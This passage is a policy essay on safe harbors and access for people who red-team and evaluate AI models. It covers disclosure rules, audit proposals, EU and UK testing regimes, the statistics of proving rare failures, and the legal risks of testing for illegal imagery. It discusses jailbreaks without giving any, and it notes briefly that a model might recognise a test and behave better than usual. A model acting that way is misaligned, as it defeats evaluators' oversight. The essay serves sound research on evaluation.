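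In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had put in scope, and avoid disrupting the service or harming other users. If they came across someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They would also have to follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and then waiting, usually 90 days, before publishing the details.

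These duties come from ordinary software security, and the waiting period fits AI imperfectly. An engineer can often fix a leaking database in a day and then show that the leak has stopped. But fixing a jailbreak may mean retraining the model, and a slightly different prompt may still work afterward. The 90 days are useful even so, because they give the company time to reduce the danger without letting it keep users uninformed indefinitely.

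Longpre and colleagues also surveyed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. None had a full safe harbor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected security research, and OpenAI had extended that protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported any forbidden output immediately, but it made no explicit promise about lawsuits. The survey found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

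"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether each suspension was unfair.

The survey examined companies when their main models were GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. At least one of its findings is out of date, since Anthropic now hears appeals and publishes how many it grants.

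### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise now

Anthropic still protects people who look for security flaws in its infrastructure far better than people who test its models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models. The May 7, 2026 rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of flaws, similarly exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations.

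Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, but this is not a promise to tolerate the testing that found them, and the company's usage policy still requires prior authorization. One way to get permission is through Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires an application and a signed non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI draws much the same line. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks, although the company periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. As of June 2026, its disclosure page welcomed "hackers acting in good faith" and linked to its bug bounty rules. OpenAI made no promise on that page about lawsuits or accounts, so a model-safety researcher could not tell from it whether the wider safe harbor of 2024 still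 applied.

OpenAI also has a network of outside red-teamers. Johnson reports that the company selects them by application, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. People selected by either company know what they are allowed to do. Anyone else who reports a jailbreak will probably be thanked, but has no clear promise of protection if the company closes their account.

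### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI that any company using its platform can adopt. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* begins by declaring good-faith AI research to be authorized activity. This declaration is valuable to researchers because computer-crime law in both the United States and Britain depends on authorization.

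Two conditions follow. The company must own or control the AI system, and the researcher must report the research to the company while the program is active. Someone who runs a thousand bias prompts and finds nothing might not think there is anything to report, but would be wise to send in the result anyway. A company that adopts the statement then makes these promises:

- It exempts the research from its terms of service and usage policy where they would interfere, though only "on a limited basis".
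- It will not sue the researcher or report them to others, even for bypassing technical measures that protect the system.
- If someone else takes legal action, it will help make known that the research was in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and the company has the information.

The definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's but drops the word "solely" and covers testing for an "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, so a test for racial bias now fits easily. It is narrower in one respect, because the results must primarily serve the security or safety of the AI system being tested or the people who use it, rather than a whole class of services. But a hiring model that wrongly rejects older applicants harms people who never use it. Research on their behalf probably still qualifies, since a less biased model is arguably a safer one, though the wording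 could have been better.

The statement also gives examples of conduct that may not be in good faith. Two are familiar from security research. One is withholding findings until somebody pays, and the other is doing unnecessary damage or removing sensitive data. The third example is reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating an AI system "to create a competing product or service". This example depends on the aim of competing. A researcher who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers to study how it refuses requests is not obviously acting in bad faith, while a start-up that does so to sell a cheaper chatbot is.

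The next clause limits the protection to the adopting company's own systems, because a company can't authorize research on anyone else's or bind third parties. For example, if a bank adopts the safe harbor for a customer-service chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude, a researcher who jailbreaks it has the bank's promise but not Anthropic's. The bank's promise doesn't bind prosecutors either. The statement ends by asking researchers to contact the company first about anything it doesn't clearly cover.

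The statement contains no promise to keep accounts open, so it is mainly a legal safe harbor. A researcher suspended by an automated filter could cite the exemption from the terms of service, but the statement includes no appeal process.

### Who has adopted it

HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the AI safe harbor. It listed Anthropic among its customers, but the AI safe harbor field is empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which suggests Anthropic had not adopted it for that program. There appears to be no published count of companies that have adopted it.

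Companies could well be slow to adopt the safe harbor for AI. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, its guidance for companies, explains that new programs get the older safe harbor for security research by default, while a company must choose to add the one for AI. HackerOne introduced the older one in 2022, and *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by pwnkit, a maker of automated security-testing software, found it in 171 of 590 programs in May 2026. Adopting a safe harbor also does not change which systems a program allows researchers to test, so a company could display the badge on its page and leave its main chatbot out of scope.

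### Whether fear deters useful research

The case for safe harbors starts from the claim that researchers avoid useful work because they fear losing their accounts or being sued. The direct evidence for this is thin. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they admit the sample is imperfect. It left out people who had decided against safety research, the most important group to include when studying deterrence.

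The proposal plausibly suggests that researchers who don't give up might still choose milder attacks, or test text rather than images, to avoid trouble, and might share findings only with close contacts. It also reports that Llama models were popular partly because researchers could run them locally, where nobody could suspend their accounts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that people also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test.

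In a parallel case from social media, Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, formerly Twitter, for fear that Elon Musk might sue them. But X had recently been hostile to researchers, and AI companies have been less so. Longpre and colleagues call OpenAI's enforcement "often lax", and their proposal gives examples of suspended accounts but none of an AI developer suing someone over a safety test. Outside AI, Insurance Journal (2022) wrote that worries about prosecutors using the hacking law against innocuous activity were "largely theoretical", but noted that critics could point to many instances of what they saw as misuse.

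The many published jailbreaking studies show that fear hasn't stopped the field, although they can't show how many studies were never started. There is better evidence that fear affects which models people test than that it stops them from testing, and the evidence is stronger for fear of losing an account than for fear of a lawsuit. If losing an account is the greater deterrent, the technical safe harbor is more urgent than the legal one, yet HackerOne's statement mostly omits it.

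However, the case for safe harbors depends only partly on measuring researchers' fear. A company gives up very little by promising not to sue honest researchers if it never intended to sue them. A technical safe harbor is more burdensome for the company, so the quality of the evidence matters more in that case.

### Whether later review can tell researchers from abusers

Safe harbor protection depends on conduct, which a reviewer can examine afterward. Someone who steals data or never reports the flaw gets no protection. This is the standard reply to a company that worries criminals would use a safe harbor as cover.

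This works well for lawsuits, because courts examine conduct after the event anyway, but less well for decisions about suspending accounts. If a customer is extracting instructions for a nerve agent, the company has to decide immediately whether to cut off access, because a later review can't undo the disclosure. A report doesn't prove innocence either, since an abuser could take what they wanted and then file one.

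OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the same difficulty in computer security. A user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", for example, may want to repair the code or break into it. OpenAI concedes that its restrictions have made good-faith work harder, and it responds by giving trusted users more access.

Longpre and colleagues also suggest that researchers register their name, institution, API key, topic and timetable in advance. If the account later triggered a warning, the company would compare its activity with the registered plan. A plan to test for racial bias, for example, would not justify a week of questions about pathogens. A researcher who was still suspended could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

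One of the tests for exemption in their sketch is whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution. This leaves an awkward gap, because the artist who exposed Midjourney's copying had no such affiliation, and neither do many hobbyists who find jailbreaks. A nonprofit could sponsor them, but it would have to take responsibility for people it barely knows.

The best arrangement probably depends on how dangerous the output is. For tests of bias, copying or bad language, review after the test is enough, because a dishonest tester gains almost nothing. A company has good reason to check people before they start if the tests involve biological weapons or working cyberattacks.

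### Whether companies should judge good faith

In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Anthropic's bug bounty rules still contained that phrase in May 2026, though Anthropic adds that it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its rules. A safe harbor protects researchers much less when the company that offers it also decides whether it applies. The company is most tempted to decide against researchers when their findings are embarrassing, which is also when they need protection.

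Companies can also adjust the definition of good faith. IBM (2025) uses nearly the Justice Department's wording, but requires researchers to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". If harm to IBM includes bad publicity, a researcher who publishes an accurate paper could fail to meet the definition.

In its guidance, HackerOne recommends that a company not decide alone whether research was done in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted best practice. HackerOne also advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively. This is good advice, but the safe harbor statement itself doesn't include it, and the guidance doesn't name anyone to settle a dispute.

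Companies have good reason to make the first decision quickly, because they hold the logs, know which other accounts sent the same prompts, and bear much of the blame if they leave a dangerous user connected. But those reasons don't justify making the decision final, since a company can show the relevant logs to an independent reviewer in confidence.

Companies raise several further objections:

- **Volume.** In GitHub's *Raising the bar*, the software platform says that reports have increased significantly across the industry as AI tools make security research easier. Appeals would add to this load, and Anthropic already receives hundreds of thousands from users of every sort. A promise not to sue adds no work per report, though, and registering researchers in advance would keep their appeals out of the general queue.
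- **Secrets.** Longpre and colleagues accept that opening systems to more researchers makes confidentiality harder to enforce. But a tester who uses an ordinary account sees nothing that other customers can't.
- **No clear fix.** Companies prefer to pay for flaws that an engineer can repair, and many jailbreaks don't qualify. That is a reason to withhold a reward, but not to withhold protection.
- **Existing programs.** Companies already invite outside testers. They also choose them, however, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees makes it easier to get in.

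### The state AI bills

If companies won't make these promises, legislators could require them. Europe's code of practice for AI developers includes some commitments to outside evaluators. In the United States, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states and found no safe harbor for researchers in any of them. Four of the bills are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

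The bills require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, and they create no new offense for researchers. Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe harbors, is mostly concerned about the indirect effect on people who use AI models to test other systems. A Michigan bill, for instance, requires developers to address the risk of a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That duty gives developers another reason to refuse a security professional's request, even when the professional has permission to test the target.

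Disclose.io labels this an inference, and the bills' thresholds weaken it. The Michigan bill concerns more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and ordinary security tests cause nothing near that much harm. Developers also refused such requests before anyone drafted these bills. Still, a cautious company may restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, including capabilities that are useful for small, lawful tests.

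Connecticut's law handles authorized testing best. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. If a hospital hires someone to test its network with an AI model, the test is not a cyberattack, so the model's developer doesn't have to plan for it as one.

A safe harbor would go further and bar the developer from treating the test as misuse. In Connecticut, the developer can still refuse the tester's request or close the account. The definition does even less for someone who red-teams the model itself against the developer's wishes, because that person lacks authorization. Such a tester might fall outside the definition for a different reason, since making a chatbot say something forbidden usually impairs no data or system. The developer could still enforce its contract.

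### When the company does not answer

Suppose a researcher finds that a prompt makes a popular chatbot reveal fragments of other customers' conversations. The researcher stops testing, reports the flaw the same day and deletes the fragments. They get an automated receipt but no other reply, even after sending reminders at 30 and 60 days. When the 90 days run out, the prompt presumably still works.

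Something like this may already have happened. ClawdBytes' *Cross model context inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays an unverified claim by a pseudonymous researcher, who says they reported a serious flaw to Anthropic and regulators through 14 channels and had no substantive response after 94 days.

The 90-day wait before publishing a flaw is a convention with no special legal force. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a period agreed in advance, but a company that never replies has not agreed to one. In the United States, publishing true information about a flaw is generally lawful, though the researcher may have accepted rules that restrict it.

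Under Anthropic's rules, a researcher must not disclose a flaw, or even its existence, until the company confirms in writing. Read literally, this lets Anthropic prevent publication indefinitely by not replying, and a researcher who publishes anyway could lose the safe harbor for the original test. But Anthropic also promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, and says it asks only to coordinate timing. If it ignored a report for 90 days, the researcher could fairly argue that it had failed to coordinate. That argument might not succeed, because Anthropic decides who qualifies for the safe harbor.

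HackerOne's AI statement is more favorable to this researcher because it protects research they have reported and sets no rule about publication, although a company's other program rules might. Under the Justice Department's definition, the main question would be whether the researcher was using the information primarily to make people safer. Warning customers clearly does that, but publishing a working prompt before the flaw is fixed is harder to defend, because attackers can use it immediately.

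OpenAI has claimed the right to publish when it is in a similar position. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other organizations' software, allows disclosure when the organization has not acted "with appropriate diligence after receiving notice", or when disclosure is essential to protect users or the public interest. A company that relies on this principle would have trouble explaining why an outside researcher may not do the same.

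The researcher should therefore publish the finding but leave out some details. Before the deadline, it is worth trying another route, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers reach unresponsive companies. In Europe, a data-protection authority can demand answers about leaked conversations. The researcher can tell the company the planned publication date, but should not ask for money or anything else in return for silence, since that would look like extortion. In the published account, the researcher can name the product, describe the kind of data at risk and advise customers not to enter sensitive information, but withhold the prompt until the company repairs the flaw.

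If criminals were already using the prompt, customers would need the warning well before day 90. If the flaw instead made the chatbot give usable instructions for a biological weapon, a public warning would do little for customers and might attract people who would misuse it, so the researcher would do better to take the details to a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. A researcher who found the flaw through a private bounty program should first read the non-disclosure agreement, because it may bar them from publishing.

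## Independent evaluation: being allowed to test and being able to

A researcher with a complete safe harbor and an ordinary account can show that a chatbot sometimes fails. Showing that it is safe takes far more queries and often requires access that customers don't have. Permission without greater access therefore helps a lot with finding flaws, but little with checking a company's claim that serious flaws are rare.

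Adan and colleagues draw several conditions for credible outside testing from earlier research, and legal protection is only one of them. Evaluators also need access to the model and an institution that others take seriously. Well-funded groups in rich countries have most of the access and institutional credibility, and a promise not to sue does not change that.

### What each kind of access can show

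Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will not help anyone break into a computer network. An evaluator with an ordinary account can try to refute the claim. If the chatbot refuses every request, the evaluator learns only that those requests failed, not whether the model lacked the skill. Charnock and colleagues think this basic access might be enough to evaluate a minor update to an existing model, or a new model that poses little systemic risk.

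Higher query limits let the evaluator estimate how often the chatbot fails and whether it fails more in Welsh than in English, but they don't show why it fails.

Testing a version of the model without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only", shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If even this version cannot plan the break-in, a jailbreak of the public version probably won't help an attacker much, provided that the evaluator tried hard and the model was not hiding its ability. If it can, the company's claim depends entirely on the safeguards, and the evaluator can concentrate on attacking them. For a release that is much more capable than the last, Charnock and colleagues recommend at least grey-box access.

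An evaluator needs internal documents to support claims about the company's conduct. These documents can show whether the test questions were in the training data, how many times staff ran a test before publishing a result, and what staff did when a result was bad. Prompting the model, however many times, would not reveal this. But the company wrote the documents, so the evaluator also needs to test the model or interview staff to check them.

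### The arithmetic of rare failures

When a test finds no failures, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If a model fails at random in a proportion *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. After 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

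To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 300,000 trials without one. At a rate of one in 100,000, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day would still fail this way about a thousand times daily.

If an account allows 1,000 prompts a day, 300,000 prompts take 300 days, and the provider may well replace the model before the test ends. Through a programming interface that accepts 60 requests a minute, the same prompts would take about three and a half days and, at a cent each, cost $3,000. So speed and cost don't always rule out a large test. In tests on dangerous subjects, account enforcement is often the tighter limit. If the company suspends the researcher after 300 requests for help with a cyberattack, the researcher can't show that the failure rate is below 1%.

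The rule also assumes that trials are independent, and test prompts rarely are. Evaluators often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300,000 prompts are then equivalent to roughly 88,000 independent ones, and the one-in-100,000 claim would need about a million prompts.

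### What eight test suites can prove

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, published these calculations in July 2026 and applied them to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. A perfect score on AdvBench, a popular collection of 520 harmful requests, shows with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. For the largest suite, the limit is one in 701.

Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. To rule out a 1% failure rate, an evaluator needs 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the suites has. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 98% chance even on the largest suite.

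Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful answers. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a new version halves that rate. AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and the largest suite has a 59% chance. An evaluator would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many announcements that a new model is safer than the last one rely on tests too small to show whether it is.

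This audit is mostly a calculation from the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the eight suites don't directly measure harmful answers. XSTest measures how often a model refuses 250 safe prompts, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The percentages therefore don't rank the suites by quality. The conclusion that the suites can rule out common failures but not rare ones is solid, because it depends only on the arithmetic.

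Kaur also defends testing against people who dismiss it, arguing that a perfect score is strong evidence if harm is fairly common. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times on AdvBench, so a perfect score would be surprising and would carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A single failure is more informative than a perfect score only when the harm rate being tested for is below about 1.3 in 1,000.

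Skilled red-teaming can also provide far more evidence with fewer attempts. If a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, its failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to provide as much evidence about a one-in-1,000 harm. But an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after seeing the last answer, has run only one trial. And a campaign that succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against dangerous ones provides little evidence when it fails, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a good test.

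The evaluator can know that the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model only by trying it on one. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that companies routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. An outsider with an ordinary account has no such model for the most dangerous abilities. A well-chosen model without safeguards may therefore be more useful to an evaluator than another 100,000 queries. The control helps less if the model being evaluated recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

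Outsiders also don't know what real attackers type. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the suites don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this, but the companies' own logs would help.

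Published results can be impossible to interpret fully without the underlying records. Anthropic reported that its older model Claude 2 gave a worrying response to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were worrying. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble (0.33% to 3.09%), but not how often a user would get a worrying response. An evaluator with the internal results could quickly work that out.

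### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, would give outside auditors access to non-public information so they could verify a leading developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and who decides on a release, because testing one model can miss risks that come from elsewhere.

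The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions. Level 1, which the proposal recommends as a baseline for all frontier developers, matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and covers risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors take progressively less for granted, until at level 4 they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet do this, as it would require, for example, some way to confirm that the model being tested is the one the company actually runs.

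Auditors get more access at higher levels. This access can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system could summarize material too sensitive for any of them to see. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

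To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The proposal also recommends a body to oversee the auditors. The most serious problem is how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. The proposal calls for urgent work on this but doesn't settle on an answer.

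Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain business if companies adopted the plan. That is no reason to reject it, since people who have done the work know where access falls short. But auditing wouldn't replace open research. An auditor checks a company's claims against standards, and those standards may not cover what an artist wants to know, such as whether an image generator copies film stills.

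### Access by invitation

Most deep access today is by the developer's invitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes custom contracts whose terms are rarely public, and says developers can substantially influence what evaluators test, when they test it and what they publish. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism.

The companies' internal checks don't make up for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice, but outsiders without access have little other evidence.

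### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published on July 10, 2025, sets out one way to fulfil them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary. A company can refuse to sign and comply in some other way, as Meta chose to do that July.

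Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before releasing it. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The evaluators should get enough computing power, time and access to the model, including, where appropriate, access to its internals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

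After release, signatories promise an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The same exception for safer models applies. The company must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and may not train its models on the tests without the evaluators' permission. It also promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for the testing or for publishing the findings, which would rule out suspending an account as well as suing. The evaluators must meet these conditions:

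- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly allows it.
- They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
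- They don't use the findings to threaten anyone. Disclosure under a policy agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless more time is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days customary in software security. The period runs even if the company doesn't respond.

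On paper, this is the best combination of access and protection that any major jurisdiction has produced, but it covers few people. The promise protects evaluators the company has accepted, so someone who jailbreaks the same model from an ordinary account probably can't rely on it. The company also decides what number of evaluators is adequate. The chapter was also written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

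Evaluators probably can't enforce a voluntary code in court either, but the Commission can put pressure on companies through the AI Act. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including its power to demand access to a model, began on August 2, 2026. The act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model without the company's invitation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

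### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data held by very large platforms and search engines. The article applies to one chatbot, ChatGPT, from January 2027.

Researchers who want non-public data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures a company takes against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers who want data that is already public on the service don't need to belong to a research organization, but they must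 meet the other conditions.

For a chatbot, the non-public data could be very useful. Records of how often safeguards fail in real conversations would spare researchers the cost of 300,000 test prompts and any doubt about whether those prompts resemble real use, although the privacy problems would be considerable. The right to public data will probably help less, because an answer that ChatGPT writes for one user is not obviously public.

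### Government testing in the United States and Britain

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) questions how voluntary it is. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

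The framework doesn't give independent researchers access, and they can't easily judge the government's tests either. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in early November officials refused to release information about it. Outsiders can't tell what a clean result means without knowing the method, the number of trials and the failures.

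Britain has more technical experience, with over 100 technical specialists at its AI Security Institute, but less power, because the institute depends on developers' cooperation. The AI minister told Parliament on October 12 that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A university department has little hope of getting better access by asking when a national institute has to negotiate for its own.

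On October 19, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalize those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

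Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose makers might delay releases there. Smith cites research finding that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The complaint about scrutiny is fair. The figures are weaker evidence against testing powers, because Britain had none when the delays occurred, though they do show that companies are willing to make British customers wait.

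A parliamentary committee wants the government to have firmer powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of companies' claims. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company reach different conclusions. It also acknowledges that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. The effectiveness of a British power to test would therefore depend partly on how much those firms value British customers.

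### Selected evaluators or open access

Selective access is well justified when the access itself is dangerous, as with a model that has no safeguards. The company has reason to check who the evaluators are and how well they protect their computers. Selection also keeps trade secrets among people who have signed an agreement. A skilled campaign with a positive control can reveal as much as thousands of ordinary prompts, so a few well-equipped evaluators may learn more about a rare danger than many people with free accounts.

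These arrangements make evaluation less independent. A company that chooses its evaluators can pass over the critical ones without forbidding criticism. The EU code's qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work, which is reasonable for testing biological risks but would exclude many people who find unexpected faults. Governments also have their own interests. The US government, for instance, buys AI systems as well as testing them, and may want some of the capabilities that worry others.

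With open access, evaluators don't need the company's favor, and a rival can repeat a test that looks wrong. Evaluators can also ask questions that neither the company nor a regulator thought of. However, open access to a hosted model is almost always black-box, so outsiders can find a failure but can't always explain it or say how rare it is.

Companies should let any identified researcher who is testing for bias, factual errors or copying send large numbers of queries at a reasonable price. Vetting is justified for access to models without safeguards, but the company shouldn't do it alone. A regulator or an independent body could approve evaluators against published criteria, and the company could object on specific security grounds, much as Article 40 already provides for data. The evaluators could publish the number of trials, the number of failures and every harmless part of the method,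 so that people with ordinary accounts could repeat at least some of the work.

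## Red-teaming for outputs that are illegal to produce

An evaluator may be unable to run some tests lawfully even with the company's permission, a model without safeguards and a promise not to sue. Most red-teaming outputs, such as racist jokes or phishing emails, are legal to keep and do no harm in a researcher's files. But making or possessing child sexual abuse material is itself a crime. If a tester asks an image generator for such material and the safeguards fail, the tester has proved the flaw but may also have committed a serious offense.

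The problem also arises, less severely, with sexual images of real adults who have not consented and with "extreme pornography", a category that UK law forbids people to possess.

### Why a good motive is not enough

A British government factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 confirms that it is illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including those generated by AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and has them removed, warned that testers could commit an offense by creating one inadvertently (IWF, 2025). A true accident is less likely to be an offense than this warning suggests, because English courts require a deliberate act by someone who knows that the image is, or is likely to be, illegal. A researcher who asks for a picture of a beach and gets an illegal image therefore has a good answer to a charge of making it,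 but a red-teamer who set out to see whether the model would produce one has a much weaker answer.

English law is more lenient about possessing indecent images of children than about making them. In *Atkins v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research can be a legitimate reason for possession, though it told courts to be skeptical of such claims. This defense doesn't cover making an image, including with a generator. There is a narrower defense for people who needed to make one to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A red-teamer could try to rely on it but would have to prove it at trial, and few employers would ask their staff to take that risk. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, describes companies that want to test for this material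 as "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

Tests for non-consensual intimate images are easier to make lawful, because the British offense of creating one depends on lack of consent. An adult volunteer can agree to let testers use their likeness. But Britain also makes it an offense to request such an image without the person's consent. If a court treated a prompt as a request, a tester who named a real person without their consent could commit the offense even if the model refused.

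A company's safe harbor can't solve any of this, because it waives only the company's own claims. An American provider that adopted HackerOne's statement couldn't keep its promise not to report researchers, since federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Justice Department's good-faith policy doesn't help either, because it covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Running an image model privately on an offline computer makes no difference, because making the image is an offense wherever it happens.

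The usual process of coordinated disclosure also doesn't work for these outputs. A researcher who comes across an illegal image by accident can't attach it to a bug report, since sending it could be a further offense. It is safer to stop testing, avoid copying or forwarding the image, and contact the police or an official hotline. The researcher can still give the company the prompt and the time of the test.

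### The UK's technology testing defense

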